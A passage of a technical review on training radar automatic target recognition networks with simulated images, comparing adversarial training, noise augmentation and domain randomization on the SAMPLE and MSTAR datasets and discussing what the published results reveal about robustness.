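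In the standard MSTAR test, a network trains on 3,671 images taken at an elevation of 17 degrees and classifies 3,203 images taken at 15 degrees. Ordinary networks are close to perfect at this, but the test is not very demanding. The elevations differ by only 2 degrees, and *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* notes that, as far as its authors know, all the vehicles stood in the same field. A network can therefore do well while relying partly on the background. *IRASNet* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) cites three earlier studies that found radar recognizers doing this.

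### How the laboratory built the simulated partners

The laboratory released SAMPLE in 2019. The public part has 1,345 pairs of images in ten classes. Five are also in the standard MSTAR test: the 2S1 howitzer, the BMP-2 and BTR-70 troop carriers, the T-72 tank and the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun. The other five are American vehicles: the M1 and M60 tanks, the M2 fighting vehicle, the M35 truck and the M548 cargo carrier.

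According to DSIAC, the team that simulated the images started from 3D models left over from the MSTAR program. They corrected errors in the models, including surfaces that faced the wrong way, and rejected several that were too simple or lacked major parts. They then posed each model to match a particular vehicle, identified by its serial number, as it stood when the radar measured it. They took the positions of doors, hatches and equipment from photographs and written reports from the collection, and checked them down to a few centimeters because even a small hatch affects the echo at this wavelength. They computed the radar return with a fast approximate method and formed the images with the same collection parameters, pixel spacing and processing as MSTAR.

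The simulated ground is flat, randomly rough and empty, whereas the real ground had rocks, plants, slopes and several kinds of soil. The 3D vehicle models also lack dents and dirt. The makers acknowledged "obvious discrepancies in the background" and expected a successful recognizer to learn to ignore the background. They also trained a network on measured images and compared its internal features for simulated and measured images. For most vehicles, the two kinds of images fell into neighboring clusters that did not quite overlap.

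SAMPLE therefore mainly tests the simulator's physics and background. Camus and colleagues consider it too favorable because it hardly tests errors in the vehicle model.

### The usual test

The hardest of the challenges the laboratory proposed for the data is source-only training, in which a network trains on simulated images alone and then classifies measured ones. Most groups train on 806 simulated images at elevations of 14 to 16 degrees and test on 539 measured images at 17 degrees. Because the elevations differ, no test image is the measured counterpart of a training image.

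The split has two weaknesses. The training set is tiny for deep learning, with 116 images of the 2S1 and only 43 of the BTR-70. The azimuth, the direction from which the radar views the vehicle, runs only from 10 to 80 degrees, which leaves out most of the circle. The missing angles include the views directly from the front, side and rear, which may be the hardest.

The 539 measured test images also have simulated counterparts at 17 degrees, which the usual test leaves unused. Testing a network on both sets would show how much its clean accuracy drops for the same vehicles at the same angles, and attacking both sets would show how much its robust accuracy drops. Jang and colleagues report a result close to the clean comparison. Their ResNet, a common type of image network, correctly classified 99.92 percent of simulated images and 93.76 percent of measured ones, a drop of about 6 points.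 The training set appears to have included the simulated test images, so the 99.92 percent may be inflated.

### The first attempt at adversarial training

Lewis, Cai and Bullard tried adversarial training on the SAMPLE dataset in 2020. They trained a classifier on simulated images together with adversarial examples built from them. Their goal was to classify measured images better, not to defend against an attacker. Adversarial examples had helped networks generalize within a single domain, and the team hoped they would also push the decision boundaries outward enough to include the measured images. They compared the classifier with an off-the-shelf network on measured images. Later researchers described the gains as marginal.

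Small gains are hard to detect on this dataset because accuracy varies widely between training runs. In *Soft Segmented Randomization*, ten runs of an 18-layer ResNet trained on the plain simulated images averaged 52.5 percent accuracy on measured images, with a standard deviation of 6.2 points. For a small radar network called AConvNet, the standard deviation was 12.4 points. The runs differed only in random details such as the starting weights and the order of the images. Comparing one run of each method could therefore easily hide a real gain of 5 points or show a false one.

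### A hundred runs per setting

Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) ran the fullest study of adversarial training on SAMPLE, *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR*. They trained each configuration 100 times and averaged the results. If the standard deviation across runs is 6 points, the average has a standard error of about 0.6 points, which is small enough to compare training methods.

They first varied the share of measured images in the training set. Accuracy on the measured test set was about 50 percent with no measured training images, about 85 percent when they made up 5 percent of the training set, and above 90 percent when they made up 10 percent or more. If the training set stays at 806 images, 5 percent is about 40 images, or four of each vehicle. So a few measured images of each vehicle remove most of the drop in clean accuracy. The limit that Sehwag and colleagues proved for mixed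 training sets does not predict so large an effect.

Inkawhich and colleagues then looked for ways to get the same improvement without measured images. They tried adversarial training, adding random Gaussian noise to the training images, dropout (which switches off random units of the network during training) and label smoothing (which discourages complete confidence in any one class). For adversarial training, they limited the perturbations to 2, 4 or 8 gray levels out of 255. These limits came from earlier work by Inkawhich, Davis and colleagues (2020), who had used adversarial training to help radar recognizers cope with noise and phase errors.

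Adversarial training and Gaussian noise each raised accuracy on measured images by about 21 points on average. The best single model reached 91.87 percent, and ensembles, which combine the predictions of several networks, exceeded 95 percent.

These large gains are all in clean accuracy. Inkawhich and colleagues report no attack on the measured images, so their models' robust accuracy on those images is unknown.

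### Why the result for random noise matters

Training with Gaussian noise raised accuracy on measured images by about as much as the 21 points gained from adversarial training. This counts against the explanation that resistance to attack, learned on simulated images, carried over to measured images and raised accuracy. If that were the cause, the network trained with noise should have gained less, because it had never seen an attack.

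Differences in the background are a simpler explanation for the gain. With only 806 training images, a network can memorize the weak speckle that SAMPLE's simulator puts around each vehicle. Most of a measured image is grainier than anything in that training set. Adding fresh noise to each training image makes the simulated ground grainier and disrupts the memorized patterns. Adversarial perturbations may help for the same reason, because they also change nearly every pixel, including those in the background. The gain would then come from tolerance of clutter that the simulator left out, and we could infer nothing from it about attacks.

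One objection to this argument is that the noise was very strong. *Soft Segmented Randomization* takes its comparison method from Inkawhich and colleagues and uses noise with a standard deviation of 0.4, on images whose pixels run from 0 to 1. That standard deviation is about 13 times the largest adversarial budget, 8/255 (about 0.03). Goodfellow and colleagues found that noise training gave almost no protection, but their noise was only as large as the attack.

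A rough calculation shows why this matters. In a weighted sum over a 64 by 64 image, random noise mostly cancels, so it has to be about 64 times as large as an attack to have the same effect. Noise of 0.4 is therefore comparable to an attack with a budget of 0.006, or 1.6 gray levels out of 255, which is slightly below the smallest of the three budgets. (Clipping the pixels to their valid range would weaken the noise somewhat.)

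So noise this strong might teach a network to resist small attacks, and the noise-trained models may have had some adversarial robustness. Both methods may have widened the network's margins on simulated images, and the extra margin may have covered part of the gap to the measured ones, as the inequality in the previous section allows. Even then, we could not tell from the gain how much margin was left to resist an attacker.

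### Separating the background from the noise

Later studies changed the background and the noise separately. Peng and colleagues repeated the noise experiment with an 18-layer ResNet and averaged five runs. Gaussian noise raised accuracy on measured images from 66.5 percent to 90.9 percent, and dropout raised it to 81.1 percent. Dropout changes no pixels, so its gain of about 15 points cannot come from making the ground grainier. Much of the problem seems to be ordinary overfitting to a small set of very clean images, and several unrelated methods can reduce that overfitting.

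*Soft Segmented Randomization* gives the most direct evidence about the background. Its method sorts the brightness values of each simulated image into three overlapping groups. The two darker groups are mostly ground and shadow, and the brightest is mostly the vehicle's strong reflections. The method randomly changes the average of each darker group by up to 60 percent and its spread by up to 40 percent, leaves the brightest group unchanged, and then adjusts the pixels to fit the new distribution. This makes the ground lighter or darker and smoother or more varied, without adding random noise to individual pixels, which can be done as a separate step.

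The paper tested eight networks on the usual split, with ten runs each. The table shows the percentage of measured images classified correctly by three of the networks, and the average for all eight.

| Network | Plain simulated images | Noise only | Changed brightness only | Changed brightness and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 18 layers | 52.5 | 61.8 | 90.2 | 94.7 |
| AConvNet | 55.7 | 85.8 | 79.6 | 91.2 |
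| AM-CNN | 79.1 | 79.9 | 90.1 | 94.4 |
| Average of eight networks | 47.9 | 68.4 | 82.4 | 91.5 |

Noise alone brings an average gain of 20.5 points, close to the 21 points reported by Inkawhich and colleagues. Changing the brightness statistics without noise brings a gain of 34.6 points and does better than noise alone in seven of the eight networks. This procedure does not resemble an attack or use the network's gradient. A method with no evident connection to adversarial robustness can therefore produce much of the improvement that adversarial training brings on SAMPLE.

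The effect of noise also varies widely. In the table, it adds 30 points for AConvNet, 9 for the ResNet and less than 1 for AM-CNN, another network designed for radar. Peng and colleagues found a gain of 24 points for the same ResNet design. They cropped their images to 64 by 64 pixels, while the ResNet in the table received the full 128 by 128, most of which is ground. The tighter crop could explain why their network did better even before they added noise, though the two studies differ in other ways. Peng and colleagues also chose the noise level that performed best in the test, which makes the gain look somewhat larger than a developer with no measured images could expect.

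In a second experiment, *Soft Segmented Randomization* cut the measured vehicles and their shadows out of their original images and pasted them onto other terrain from MSTAR. The plain ResNet's accuracy rose from 52.5 to 79.7 percent, and adding noise lowered it to 76.0. The rise is hard to explain if unfamiliar background was the only problem. But in this experiment the network trained on all 1,345 simulated images, at the same elevations as the test images. The larger training set and matching angles may have outweighed the harm from the new terrain. Across the eight networks, noise still raised average accuracy from 65.1 to 75.7 percent, about half its gain on the usual split.

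### Networks designed for radar clutter

Work outside the adversarial literature has reached similar accuracy by treating the background as a radar problem. Kreucher, in *SAR-ATR Using EO-based Deep Networks*, trained more than thirty network designs on the usual split, most of them 100 times for each way of preparing the images, and used no adversarial training. Four random changes to the training images imitated specific differences between simulation and measurement:

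- shifts of up to 10 percent of the image, because real vehicles are not perfectly centered
- phase errors, which blur the image as imperfect focusing would
- added clutter with the statistics of radar echoes, at a random strength relative to the vehicle
- swaps between bright pixels and their neighbors, to imitate small errors in the 3D model or the viewing angle

Kreucher notes that radar clutter follows a Rayleigh or Weibull distribution more closely than a Gaussian one. Gaussian noise evidently helps on SAMPLE even though it doesn't accurately model what the synthetic images lack.

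How Kreucher prepared the images mattered as much as these changes. The most successful method kept only the 400 brightest of the 16,384 pixels and rounded them to six levels of brightness. This removes almost all of the ground, but it also stops a few extremely bright pixels from dominating the network, so the improvement does not come from removing the background alone. An attack on such a recognizer would have to account for gradient masking, because rounding to six levels leaves no useful gradient to follow.

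FGSM adversarial training and randomized backgrounds together did not make up for a simulator that left out radar echoes bouncing between the vehicle and the ground. These echoes change the appearance of the vehicle itself, which randomizing the background cannot correct. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* measured their effect on MSTAR, using networks trained on simulated images with both methods. Accuracy on unaltered measured images was 77.9 percent when the simulator left out the echoes, 79.4 percent when it computed them for perfectly flat ground, and between 82.3 and 86.4 percent when it computed them for rough ground.

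### What the saliency maps suggest

Inkawhich and colleagues offer evidence for a more favorable reading of their results. They examined saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence a network's decision, and compared the features the network computed for simulated and measured images. The improved models represented the two kinds of image more similarly. *Soft Segmented Randomization* cites the study as showing that noise helped the network focus on the vehicle.

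If that is right, there is some reason to expect robustness to transfer too. On the hopeful argument in the previous section, adversarial training steers a network toward strong features that simulated and measured images share, and SAMPLE's closely matched vehicles should have many of them. A network that learned these features would tolerate clutter as a result. Adversarial training and random noise could both teach a network these features, so their equal gains would not be surprising.

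Other maps are less encouraging. Those in *Soft Segmented Randomization* show a network trained on plain simulated images relying heavily on the ground. Adding noise shifts its attention toward the vehicle, but no part of the vehicle has much influence. Jang and colleagues found that networks trained on both plain and noisy simulated images still used the ground when classifying measured vehicles. One of these networks was trained with what the paper calls adversarial learning, in which a second network is trained to distinguish plain images from noisy ones and the recognizer learns features that prevent it from doing so. This training doesn't include attacks on the recognizer's decisions, so it gives no direct reason to expect robust accuracy.

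Jang and colleagues removed the ground from each image before classification, keeping only the vehicle and its shadow. The ResNet's accuracy on measured images fell from 93.8 to 70.1 percent, while on simulated images it stayed above 99.8 percent. This does not show that the ground was useful, because the removal procedure needs settings that suit one kind of image and not the other, and it sometimes removed the vehicle from measured images where the vehicle hardly stood out from the ground. Their own network learns during training where the vehicle and shadow are and suppresses everything else in its internal features. It classified 97.4 percent of the measured images correctly on the usual split. An 18-layer ResNet trained on the same noisy images reached 96.3 percent, so most of the drop in clean accuracy was eliminated without the special design.

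Even a perfect saliency map shows only which parts of an image a network relies on, not how large a change would reverse its decision. A network could rely only on the vehicle and still fail when an attacker slightly alters a few of the vehicle's reflections. We might expect robustness to transfer better in a network that relies on the vehicle than in one that relies on the ground, but only an attack on the measured images can confirm this.

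### Ensembles and SAMPLE+

The 95 percent that Inkawhich and colleagues obtained from ensembles depends on good individual networks. *SAMPLE with a side of MSTAR* (Lewis, Ashby and Zelnio, 2023) extends the dataset with the rest of the public MSTAR images, adding variants of known vehicles and vehicles that a recognizer has never seen. *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection* (Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio, 2025) uses an extended set of this kind, SAMPLE+, to test ensembles of 25 networks. The networks had to identify ten vehicles and reject all others.

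A single network trained without measured images correctly classified 43.2 percent of images of the ten known vehicles. Averaging 25 networks lowered this to 35.2 percent. With 250 measured images in training, a single network reached 86.2 percent and the average of 25 reached 92.2 percent. Averaging helps when networks make different mistakes, because these partly cancel. Flynn and colleagues found that networks trained only on simulated images strongly favored a few classes. Different starting weights do not remove a bias that comes from the shared training data, and averaging can make it more consistent.

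Inkawhich and colleagues also trained without measured images, but they had already raised each network's accuracy with noise, adversarial training and other techniques. Flynn and colleagues describe no such steps. The difference suggests that reducing the effect of the simulator's errors in each network has to come first. SAMPLE+ is also harder because the networks must learn to reject some vehicles while learning to name others, so the 43 percent is not directly comparable with results on the usual split.

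Averaging would likewise protect an ensemble against an attack if a perturbation that fooled one member did not fool the others. Szegedy and colleagues found that perturbations often fool even networks trained on different data, and the members of these ensembles share their training images. To find out how much protection averaging gives, an evaluator would need to attack the averaged prediction directly on the measured images.

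## Radar tests in which the simulated vehicles differ from the measured ones

A developer simulating a foreign tank seldom knows which hatches will be open, what equipment the crew will have strapped on, or where the tank will sit in the radar image. In SAMPLE, the simulated images match the test images in all these respects. Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022), in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, repeated the main SAMPLE experiments without this match. Accuracy fell steeply for every method. When the 3D models were poor, adversarial training held up best. They measured accuracy only on images without adversarial perturbations.

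### Copied vehicles and positions

SAMPLE poses each 3D model like the measured vehicle. It also shifts the measured images so that each vehicle sits exactly where it does in its simulated partner. Nobody could make this shift in the field, because choosing the right partner requires already knowing which vehicle is in the image. Finding a vehicle's center without a partner is also hard, because the radar captures only part of the vehicle.

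Camus and colleagues first made two small changes to the SAMPLE test. They used the measured images without the shift and added MSTAR images of other variants of the BMP-2 and T-72, taken at the same elevation and over the same range of directions. About three quarters of the test images still showed vehicles that matched their 3D models.

In a harder test, the group used none of SAMPLE's images. It took one 3D model per MSTAR class from the internet, gave its surfaces generic materials, and simulated it in MOCEM at every half degree around the full circle. The test set was the standard 3,203 measured MSTAR images, variants included. The group found many errors when it compared the 3D models with photographs and radar images of the real vehicles. The bulldozer's blade rested on the ground in the photograph but not in the model. The model of the ZIL-131 truck was 40 centimeters too long and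 had no front winch or rear bumper. In the ZSU-23-4 model, a log on the back had the radar properties of metal. In the BTR-60 model, parts at the rear sat too high, which produced corner reflections that the real vehicle does not have. Such a reflection can mislead a network in the same way as the misplaced gun discussed earlier.

The group trained an 18-layer ResNet with each method that Inkawhich and colleagues had tried, running each one 50 times. They then repeated all the runs, shifting the training images randomly by up to five pixels in each direction. The table shows the average percentage of measured images classified correctly, next to the original SAMPLE results. Mixup means training on blends of two images and their labels.

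| Training method | Original SAMPLE | Modified SAMPLE | Modified SAMPLE, shifts | MOCEM | MOCEM, shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63.8 | 33.6 | 38.5 | 23.5 | 43.1 |
| Adversarial training | 76.8 | 39.7 | 47.8 | 27.2 | 54.5 |
| Noise and dropout | 88.3 | 46.9 | 56.3 | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| Label smoothing, noise and dropout | 91.1 | 47.9 | 54.8 | 20.3 | 31.4 |
| Mixup, noise and dropout | 90.3 | 49.2 | 47.9 | 21.4 | 28.6 |
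| Adversarial training, noise and dropout | 89.5 | 47.0 | 66.1 | 21.9 | 36.9 |

On the modified SAMPLE test, the best result fell from 91.1 to 49.2 percent, and training with random shifts raised it to 66.1 percent. The unfamiliar variants cannot explain all of the remaining loss. If adversarial training with noise and dropout had kept its 89.5 percent on the matching vehicles and failed on every variant, it would still have scored about 67 percent, slightly more than it did. So the exact centering in SAMPLE must have helped even networks trained with shifts.

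With the MOCEM images, adversarial training alone was the best of the earlier methods, at 27.2 percent without shifts and 54.5 percent with them. Training converged normally in every case, so a developer without measured images would have had no warning of how badly the networks would do.

### Noise and adversarial training no longer agree

On SAMPLE, random noise helped about as much as adversarial training, which suggested that both mainly taught networks to tolerate clutter. The MOCEM results fit that explanation less well, because with random shifts, adversarial training raised accuracy by 11 points over the plain network, while noise with dropout lowered it by 13.

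The simulated ground may be the reason. The clutter in these MOCEM images was at −15 decibels, close to the average in MSTAR. SAMPLE's simulated ground is too smooth, so noise supplies some of the missing grain, but here there was less to supply and the noise still obscured the vehicle. Adversarial training helped anyway, so it probably did something other than roughen the ground. An adversarial perturbation works on whatever the network's decision is most sensitive to, and that can include the vehicle's own reflections. Training against such perturbations discourages the network from depending on any few of them, which is useful if some are in the wrong place. (The group never tested noise without dropout on these images, so dropout may have caused some of the harm.)

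This makes it more plausible that resistance to perturbation, learned on simulated images, improved recognition of the measured ones. But with a worse 3D model, more of that resistance goes toward tolerating the differences between simulated and measured images, so little may be left to stop an attacker.

### One-step attacks on randomized images

Even with random shifts, adversarial training alone left almost half of the measured images misclassified. Camus and colleagues therefore combined it with domain randomization, which roboticists had developed for training robots in simulation. The aim is to vary the simulation so widely that the measured images fall somewhere inside its range. The group later named the combined method ADASCA. It treats every training image as follows, with new random choices on each pass through the data:

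1. Take MOCEM's noise-free image of the vehicle and find the points brighter than half the maximum. Delete half of them at random.
2. Draw a resolution between about 0.20 and 0.35 meters, a clutter level between −20 and −5 decibels, a statistical distribution for the clutter, and a level of thermal noise. Compute the radar image that results from these settings.
3. Shift the image by up to five pixels in each direction.
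4. Compute the gradient of the network's loss with respect to the pixels, and alter the image by a single step with an ℓ2 length of 2.
5. Update the network's weights on the altered image.

The range of clutter power spans a factor of about 30. The group made it wide because nobody knows in advance what ground a vehicle will stand on.

The attack in step 4 takes one step under an ℓ2 limit, whereas Inkawhich and colleagues used 50 PGD steps under an ℓ∞ limit. Camus and colleagues report that both changes improved results, but they don't explain why the norm mattered. Bright reflections may explain why. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 cannot remove a bright point, but an ℓ2 budget of 2 can remove four points of full brightness. Spread evenly over a 128 by 128 pixel image, the same ℓ2 budget would change each pixel by only about four gray levels. The usual one-step ℓ2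 attack changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient, so a few influential pixels can take up much of the budget. Training against such changes is a little like training against a 3D model with some reflections missing.

Deleting bright points would make less sense on SAMPLE. *Soft Segmented Randomization* assumes that the 3D models differ little from the real vehicles. It left the brightest reflections unchanged and found that large changes to the brightest pixels lowered accuracy. When the 3D models come from the internet, some of those reflections are wrong, and a network should not rely on them.

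### What each part contributed

The group removed the parts of its system one at a time and averaged 50 training runs for each version. The table lists the versions from the one with the fewest parts at the top to the full system at the bottom.

| System | Measured MSTAR images classified correctly |
|---|---|
| ResNet, best fixed clutter level | 23.5% |
| With random shifts | 43.1% |
| With all of the domain randomization | 50.5% |
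| With adversarial training | 66.7% |
| With a larger network (DenseNet) in place of the ResNet | 73.4% |
| Averaging ten networks | 74.2% |
| Averaging over 20 shifted copies of each test image | 75.3% |

Adversarial training added 16 points, more than any other change except the random shifts. The rest of the domain randomization added 7 points, but that figure understates its value because it applies only when the developer has picked the best clutter level without randomization. At a clutter level of −20 decibels, the ResNet with shifts reached only 25.5 percent, and randomization added 25 points.

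The two techniques also seem to reinforce each other. From a baseline of 43.1 percent, adversarial training alone added 11 points and domain randomization alone added 7, but together they added almost 24. Part of the extra gain may come from the change of attack, since the 11-point result used the older 50-step version.

Angular coverage also affected accuracy. To compare their system with earlier methods on equal terms, Camus and colleagues trained a ResNet on only 386 MOCEM images of the five vehicles that SAMPLE and MSTAR share, then tested it on uncentered measured images that included the variants. It scored 64.1 percent, while the best earlier method, trained on the same number of simulated images from SAMPLE, scored 55.5 percent with random shifts. Using all 2,215 MOCEM images from the same range of directions raised the ResNet's score to 78.8 percent. In *Novel view synthesis with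 compressed sensing as data augmentation for SAR ATR*, Banas, Hill and colleagues simulated only 50 views of each MSTAR vehicle, bunched around ten directions, and their network classified 47.7 percent of the measured images correctly. Filling in the missing views by interpolation raised this to 57.3 percent.

### How much of the loss comes from the simulator?

A score of 75 percent is well below the 95 percent or more that networks usually reach after training on measured MSTAR images, but those networks are tested on the same vehicles they trained on. Banas and colleagues also consider the measured images used for training and testing too similar for a realistic test. To check how much the shared vehicles matter, Camus and colleagues trained a network on measured images that included only one variant of the BMP-2 and one of the T-72.

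| Vehicle | Same variant in training and test | Different variant in test | ADASCA trained on MOCEM images, all variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-72 | 93.4% | 71.6% | 77.2% |
| BMP-2 | 80.5% | 67.7% | 80.2% |

The last column does not show that simulated images are better training data than measured ones, because ADASCA also had a larger network, an ensemble and adversarial training, while the network trained on measured images followed a plain design from 2015. In the first two columns, changing the vehicle variant lowered accuracy by 13 to 22 points with no simulator involved. Some of the drop in clean accuracy from simulated to measured images would therefore probably remain even if the simulator modeled the radar physics perfectly.

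The difference in vehicles affects any comparison between the drop in clean accuracy and the drop in robust accuracy. An evaluator who attacked ADASCA on simulated and measured images would measure the combined effect of imperfect simulated physics and a different vehicle. To separate the two, the evaluator could attack a network trained on measured images and see how much robustness it loses when only the vehicle variant changes.

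### Better simulation raises clean accuracy further

The same group has since improved its results mainly by changing the simulation. In a 2025 comparison, Camus and colleagues trained ADASCA on images from two simulators, keeping the 3D models, materials and training method the same. ADASCA scored 80.6 percent on MSTAR when trained on MOCEM's images, 86.4 percent with images from the ray tracer Salsa, and 87.9 percent with both. The gap of almost 6 points between the simulators therefore comes from how they find and calculate reflections.

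A large share of the remaining errors involved two similar tanks, the T-72 and the T-62. The network trained on both simulators' images labeled a fifth of the T-72 images as T-62s, and counting the two tanks as one class would raise accuracy to 92.1 percent. An attacker might also succeed most easily with this pair, because many correctly classified T-72 images probably lie close to the boundary with the T-62.

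Years of work on one public test set can tune a method to that set, even if no test image enters the training data. The group addressed this concern with a blind test on another measured dataset, with different vehicles and a different radar. The team that simulated the images and trained the networks never saw the test images, and the group reports similar accuracy. The group has also adapted ADASCA to detection, where *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection* reports almost 90 percent accuracy on measured data.

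Besides the losses from missing ground echoes described in the previous section, the 2026 Salsa study, *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, found that simulating ground with the wrong roughness lowered accuracy by up to about 4 points. Accuracy was far less sensitive to the fineness of the ray tracing, staying near 85 percent while the area covered by each ray varied by a factor of 100.

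A developer who doesn't know what ground the vehicles will stand on can randomize it in the simulation. The group simulated every view of every vehicle on nine kinds of rough ground, from something like tarmac to extremely broken terrain, and picked one at random each time a training image was used. Single networks trained this way averaged 86.5 percent, as good as the best result with any one ground, and five networks together reached 87 percent. At least on MSTAR, where all the vehicles probably stood in one field, training on many kinds of ground worked as well as knowing the right one.

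### Searching for the worst physical conditions

Random settings expose a network to typical conditions, but difficult combinations may come up rarely. Clark, Walters and Zelnio (2024), in *Adversarial physics-based augmentations for robust training using synthetic data*, search for the difficult ones during training. Their work follows Clark and Zelnio (2023), in *Synthetic aperture radar physics-based image randomization for identification training*, who varied vehicles and backgrounds in physically realistic ways. The 2024 version also varies the sensor, and it uses an adversarial strategy to choose the background and sensor settings. In its general form, such training replaces the pixel perturbation in the usual objective with a set of physical settings φ:

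minimize over θ: E₍x,y₎ [ max over φ in Φ of L(θ, R(x, φ), y) ]

Here R(x, φ) is the image of vehicle x under the settings φ, and Φ is the range of settings that the developer allows. Φ takes the place of the perturbation budget and needs a similar limit. If Φ includes clutter strong enough to hide the vehicle, the search will select those settings, and the network will train on images that nobody could classify.

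Resistance to the worst physical settings is a different property from adversarial robustness, although the two share a formula. A search over clutter level, noise and resolution adjusts a handful of numbers, whereas a pixel attack on a 128-by-128-pixel image can adjust 16,384. The physical search can change the whole image far more than a pixel budget would allow, but it cannot make the coordinated small changes that fool networks. Clark and colleagues train on synthetic images and test on measured ones to compare augmentation strategies. Their approach addresses the variability of measured data, and we could not infer robust accuracy at any ε from its success.

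### Errors in the 3D model itself

Many of MOCEM's errors were in the shape of the vehicle, which is harder to randomize than the background or sensor. In *Synthetic data accuracy sensitivity to CAD model accuracy using ATR-based metrics*, Sudkamp, Nehrbass and colleagues (2019) modified 3D models in three experiments and used confusion matrices to compare how a recognizer classified the simulated data before and after the changes. Developers can use this method to find which modifications affect a recognizer's classifications, which is hard to judge by eye.

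In *SAR ATR Performance Evaluation on Spatially Perturbed Synthetically Generated Signatures*, Senczyszyn, Helman and colleagues (2025) randomly distorted a 3D model by adding uniform noise to the positions of its surfaces' corner points. They then simulated radar images from the distorted model and studied how the distortion affected a recognizer. They also varied the proportions of measured and synthetic training images, along with noise and dropout. Their target was SLICY, a test object from the MSTAR program that consists of simple radar reflectors, so they could relate the recognizer's behavior to particular shapes.

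Randomly displacing corner points simulates uncertainty about a surface's exact position. At a wavelength of 3 centimeters, moving a reflector 0.75 centimeters toward the radar shortens the round trip by half a wavelength, which is enough to make two echoes that reinforced each other cancel instead. A turret pointing the wrong way is a different kind of error because it moves many surfaces together and creates or removes whole reflections. The Salsa group plans to vary turrets and removable parts such as fuel tanks in its training images, which would address this second kind of error directly.

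### Why robust accuracy remains unknown

The MOCEM and Salsa experiments include no attack on measured images. The closest test, in the 2026 Salsa study, attacked synthetic ones. The group simulated a counterpart of each of the 3,203 MSTAR test images, at the same angles, on nine newly generated grounds. They then applied adversarial attacks to these images to imitate the differences between simulation and reality. The networks trained on varied ground classified 93.6 percent of the attacked images correctly.

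That figure cannot serve as the robust accuracy on simulated images, because the study gives no perturbation budget. The attack lowered accuracy less than the differences between Salsa's simulated images and MSTAR's measured ones did, since the same kind of network classified only about 87 percent of the unaltered measured images correctly.

One-step training adds a reason for caution. Camus and colleagues justify their choice of FGSM by citing Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, who showed that one-step training can produce real robustness on photographs. But it can also leave a network with no resistance to PGD, as mentioned earlier, a failure that Wong and colleagues called catastrophic overfitting. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and attacked them with 50-step PGD from ten random starting points:

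| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% |

Clean accuracy does not reveal the failure. The first two networks differ by 0.1 points on unaltered photographs and by 44 points under attack. Choosing by clean accuracy would have selected a failed network, because the one with the highest clean accuracy in the table has no robustness. Camus and colleagues appear to have preferred one-step training because it gave better clean accuracy, and they do not mention a random start when describing their method. Their ResNet has 66.7 percent clean accuracy on measured images, so its robust accuracy on those images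 could be anywhere from zero to 66.7 percent.

The ℓ2 limit makes complete failure less likely. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, found that catastrophic overfitting occurs mainly under the ℓ∞ norm. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, robustness from one-step ℓ∞ training collapsed under a 50-step PGD attack, while robustness from one-step ℓ2 training remained stable. They attribute the collapse to gradients concentrated in a few pixels. An ℓ∞ step moves every pixel by the full amount, however small its gradient, so the step can point in a very different direction from the gradient.

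The reassurance is limited because their ℓ2 budget was only 32/255, or about 0.13. Spread evenly, that changes each pixel value by a little over half a gray level, compared with about four for the radar images if their pixels run from 0 to 1. In Mehouachi and Jabari's analysis, a single step approximates the best attack well when the budget is small relative to how quickly the gradient changes direction. The approximation gets worse as the budget grows, so stability at 0.13 does not guarantee stability at the radar budget of 2.

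Even successful ℓ2 training might offer little protection against the ℓ∞ attacks that radar researchers usually run. Mehouachi and Jabari found that ℓ2-trained networks had limited robustness to ℓ∞ attacks. On a 128 by 128 pixel image, a perturbation that changes every pixel by the full ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 8, four times that of the perturbations in ADASCA's training.

To test the complete system, an evaluator would also need to attack the ensemble's averaged prediction, rather than run a standard attack on one of its networks. The 2022 version also averages over randomly shifted copies of each image, so an attack on it would have to use a gradient averaged over many random shifts.

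## Radar recognizers under attack: what has been measured and what is missing

Almost every radar study that reports an attack trains and tests its recognizer on the same kind of image, either simulated or measured. A few studies transfer perturbations from simulated images to measured ones, but they attack recognizers trained on measured images. These studies still show how robust a radar recognizer can be on measured data, and to what extent the same attacks work on simulated and measured images.

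### Simulated training and simulated testing

The Lincoln Laboratory experiment by Goodwin and colleagues used only simulated data. The group built 715 3D targets, one to four meters long, in four shapes (cylinder, cone, cylinder with a domed end, and hourglass), and put a ring or groove on about half of them. It simulated 1,000 radar images of each target, varying the target's orientation, the radar's altitude and flight path, and the noise. None of the targets was a vehicle, but the task was still fairly hard because a cone and a cylinder look much the same to a radar from behind.

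The group trained one small network in six ways. In pose training, the network also learned to estimate the target's orientation. Similarity training made the network's internal features more alike for targets that shared a class, size and orientation. Adversarial training applied FGSM to the received signal.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.6 ± 1.1% | 0.0201 ± 0.0011 |
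| Pose | 89.9 ± 0.9% | 0.0209 ± 0.0006 |
| Similarity | 92.1 ± 1.3% | 0.0204 ± 0.0008 |
| Pose and similarity | 91.2 ± 1.3% | 0.0204 ± 0.0018 |
| Adversarial | 87.1 ± 0.6% | 0.0213 ± 0.0011 |
| Adversarial and similarity | 88.9 ± 0.5% | 0.0224 ± 0.0026 |

Combining adversarial and similarity training gave the highest index, 11 percent above ordinary training, but the uncertainty in that value is larger than the gain. An index near 0.02 is also small in absolute terms. A typical change of about one decibel per pixel or less was enough to fool even the best network.

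A mismatch between training and testing may explain part of the small gain. The networks were trained against changes to the signal, but the index is computed with DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change to the finished image that changes the network's classification. A network could therefore have become more robust to signal changes without much change in its index.

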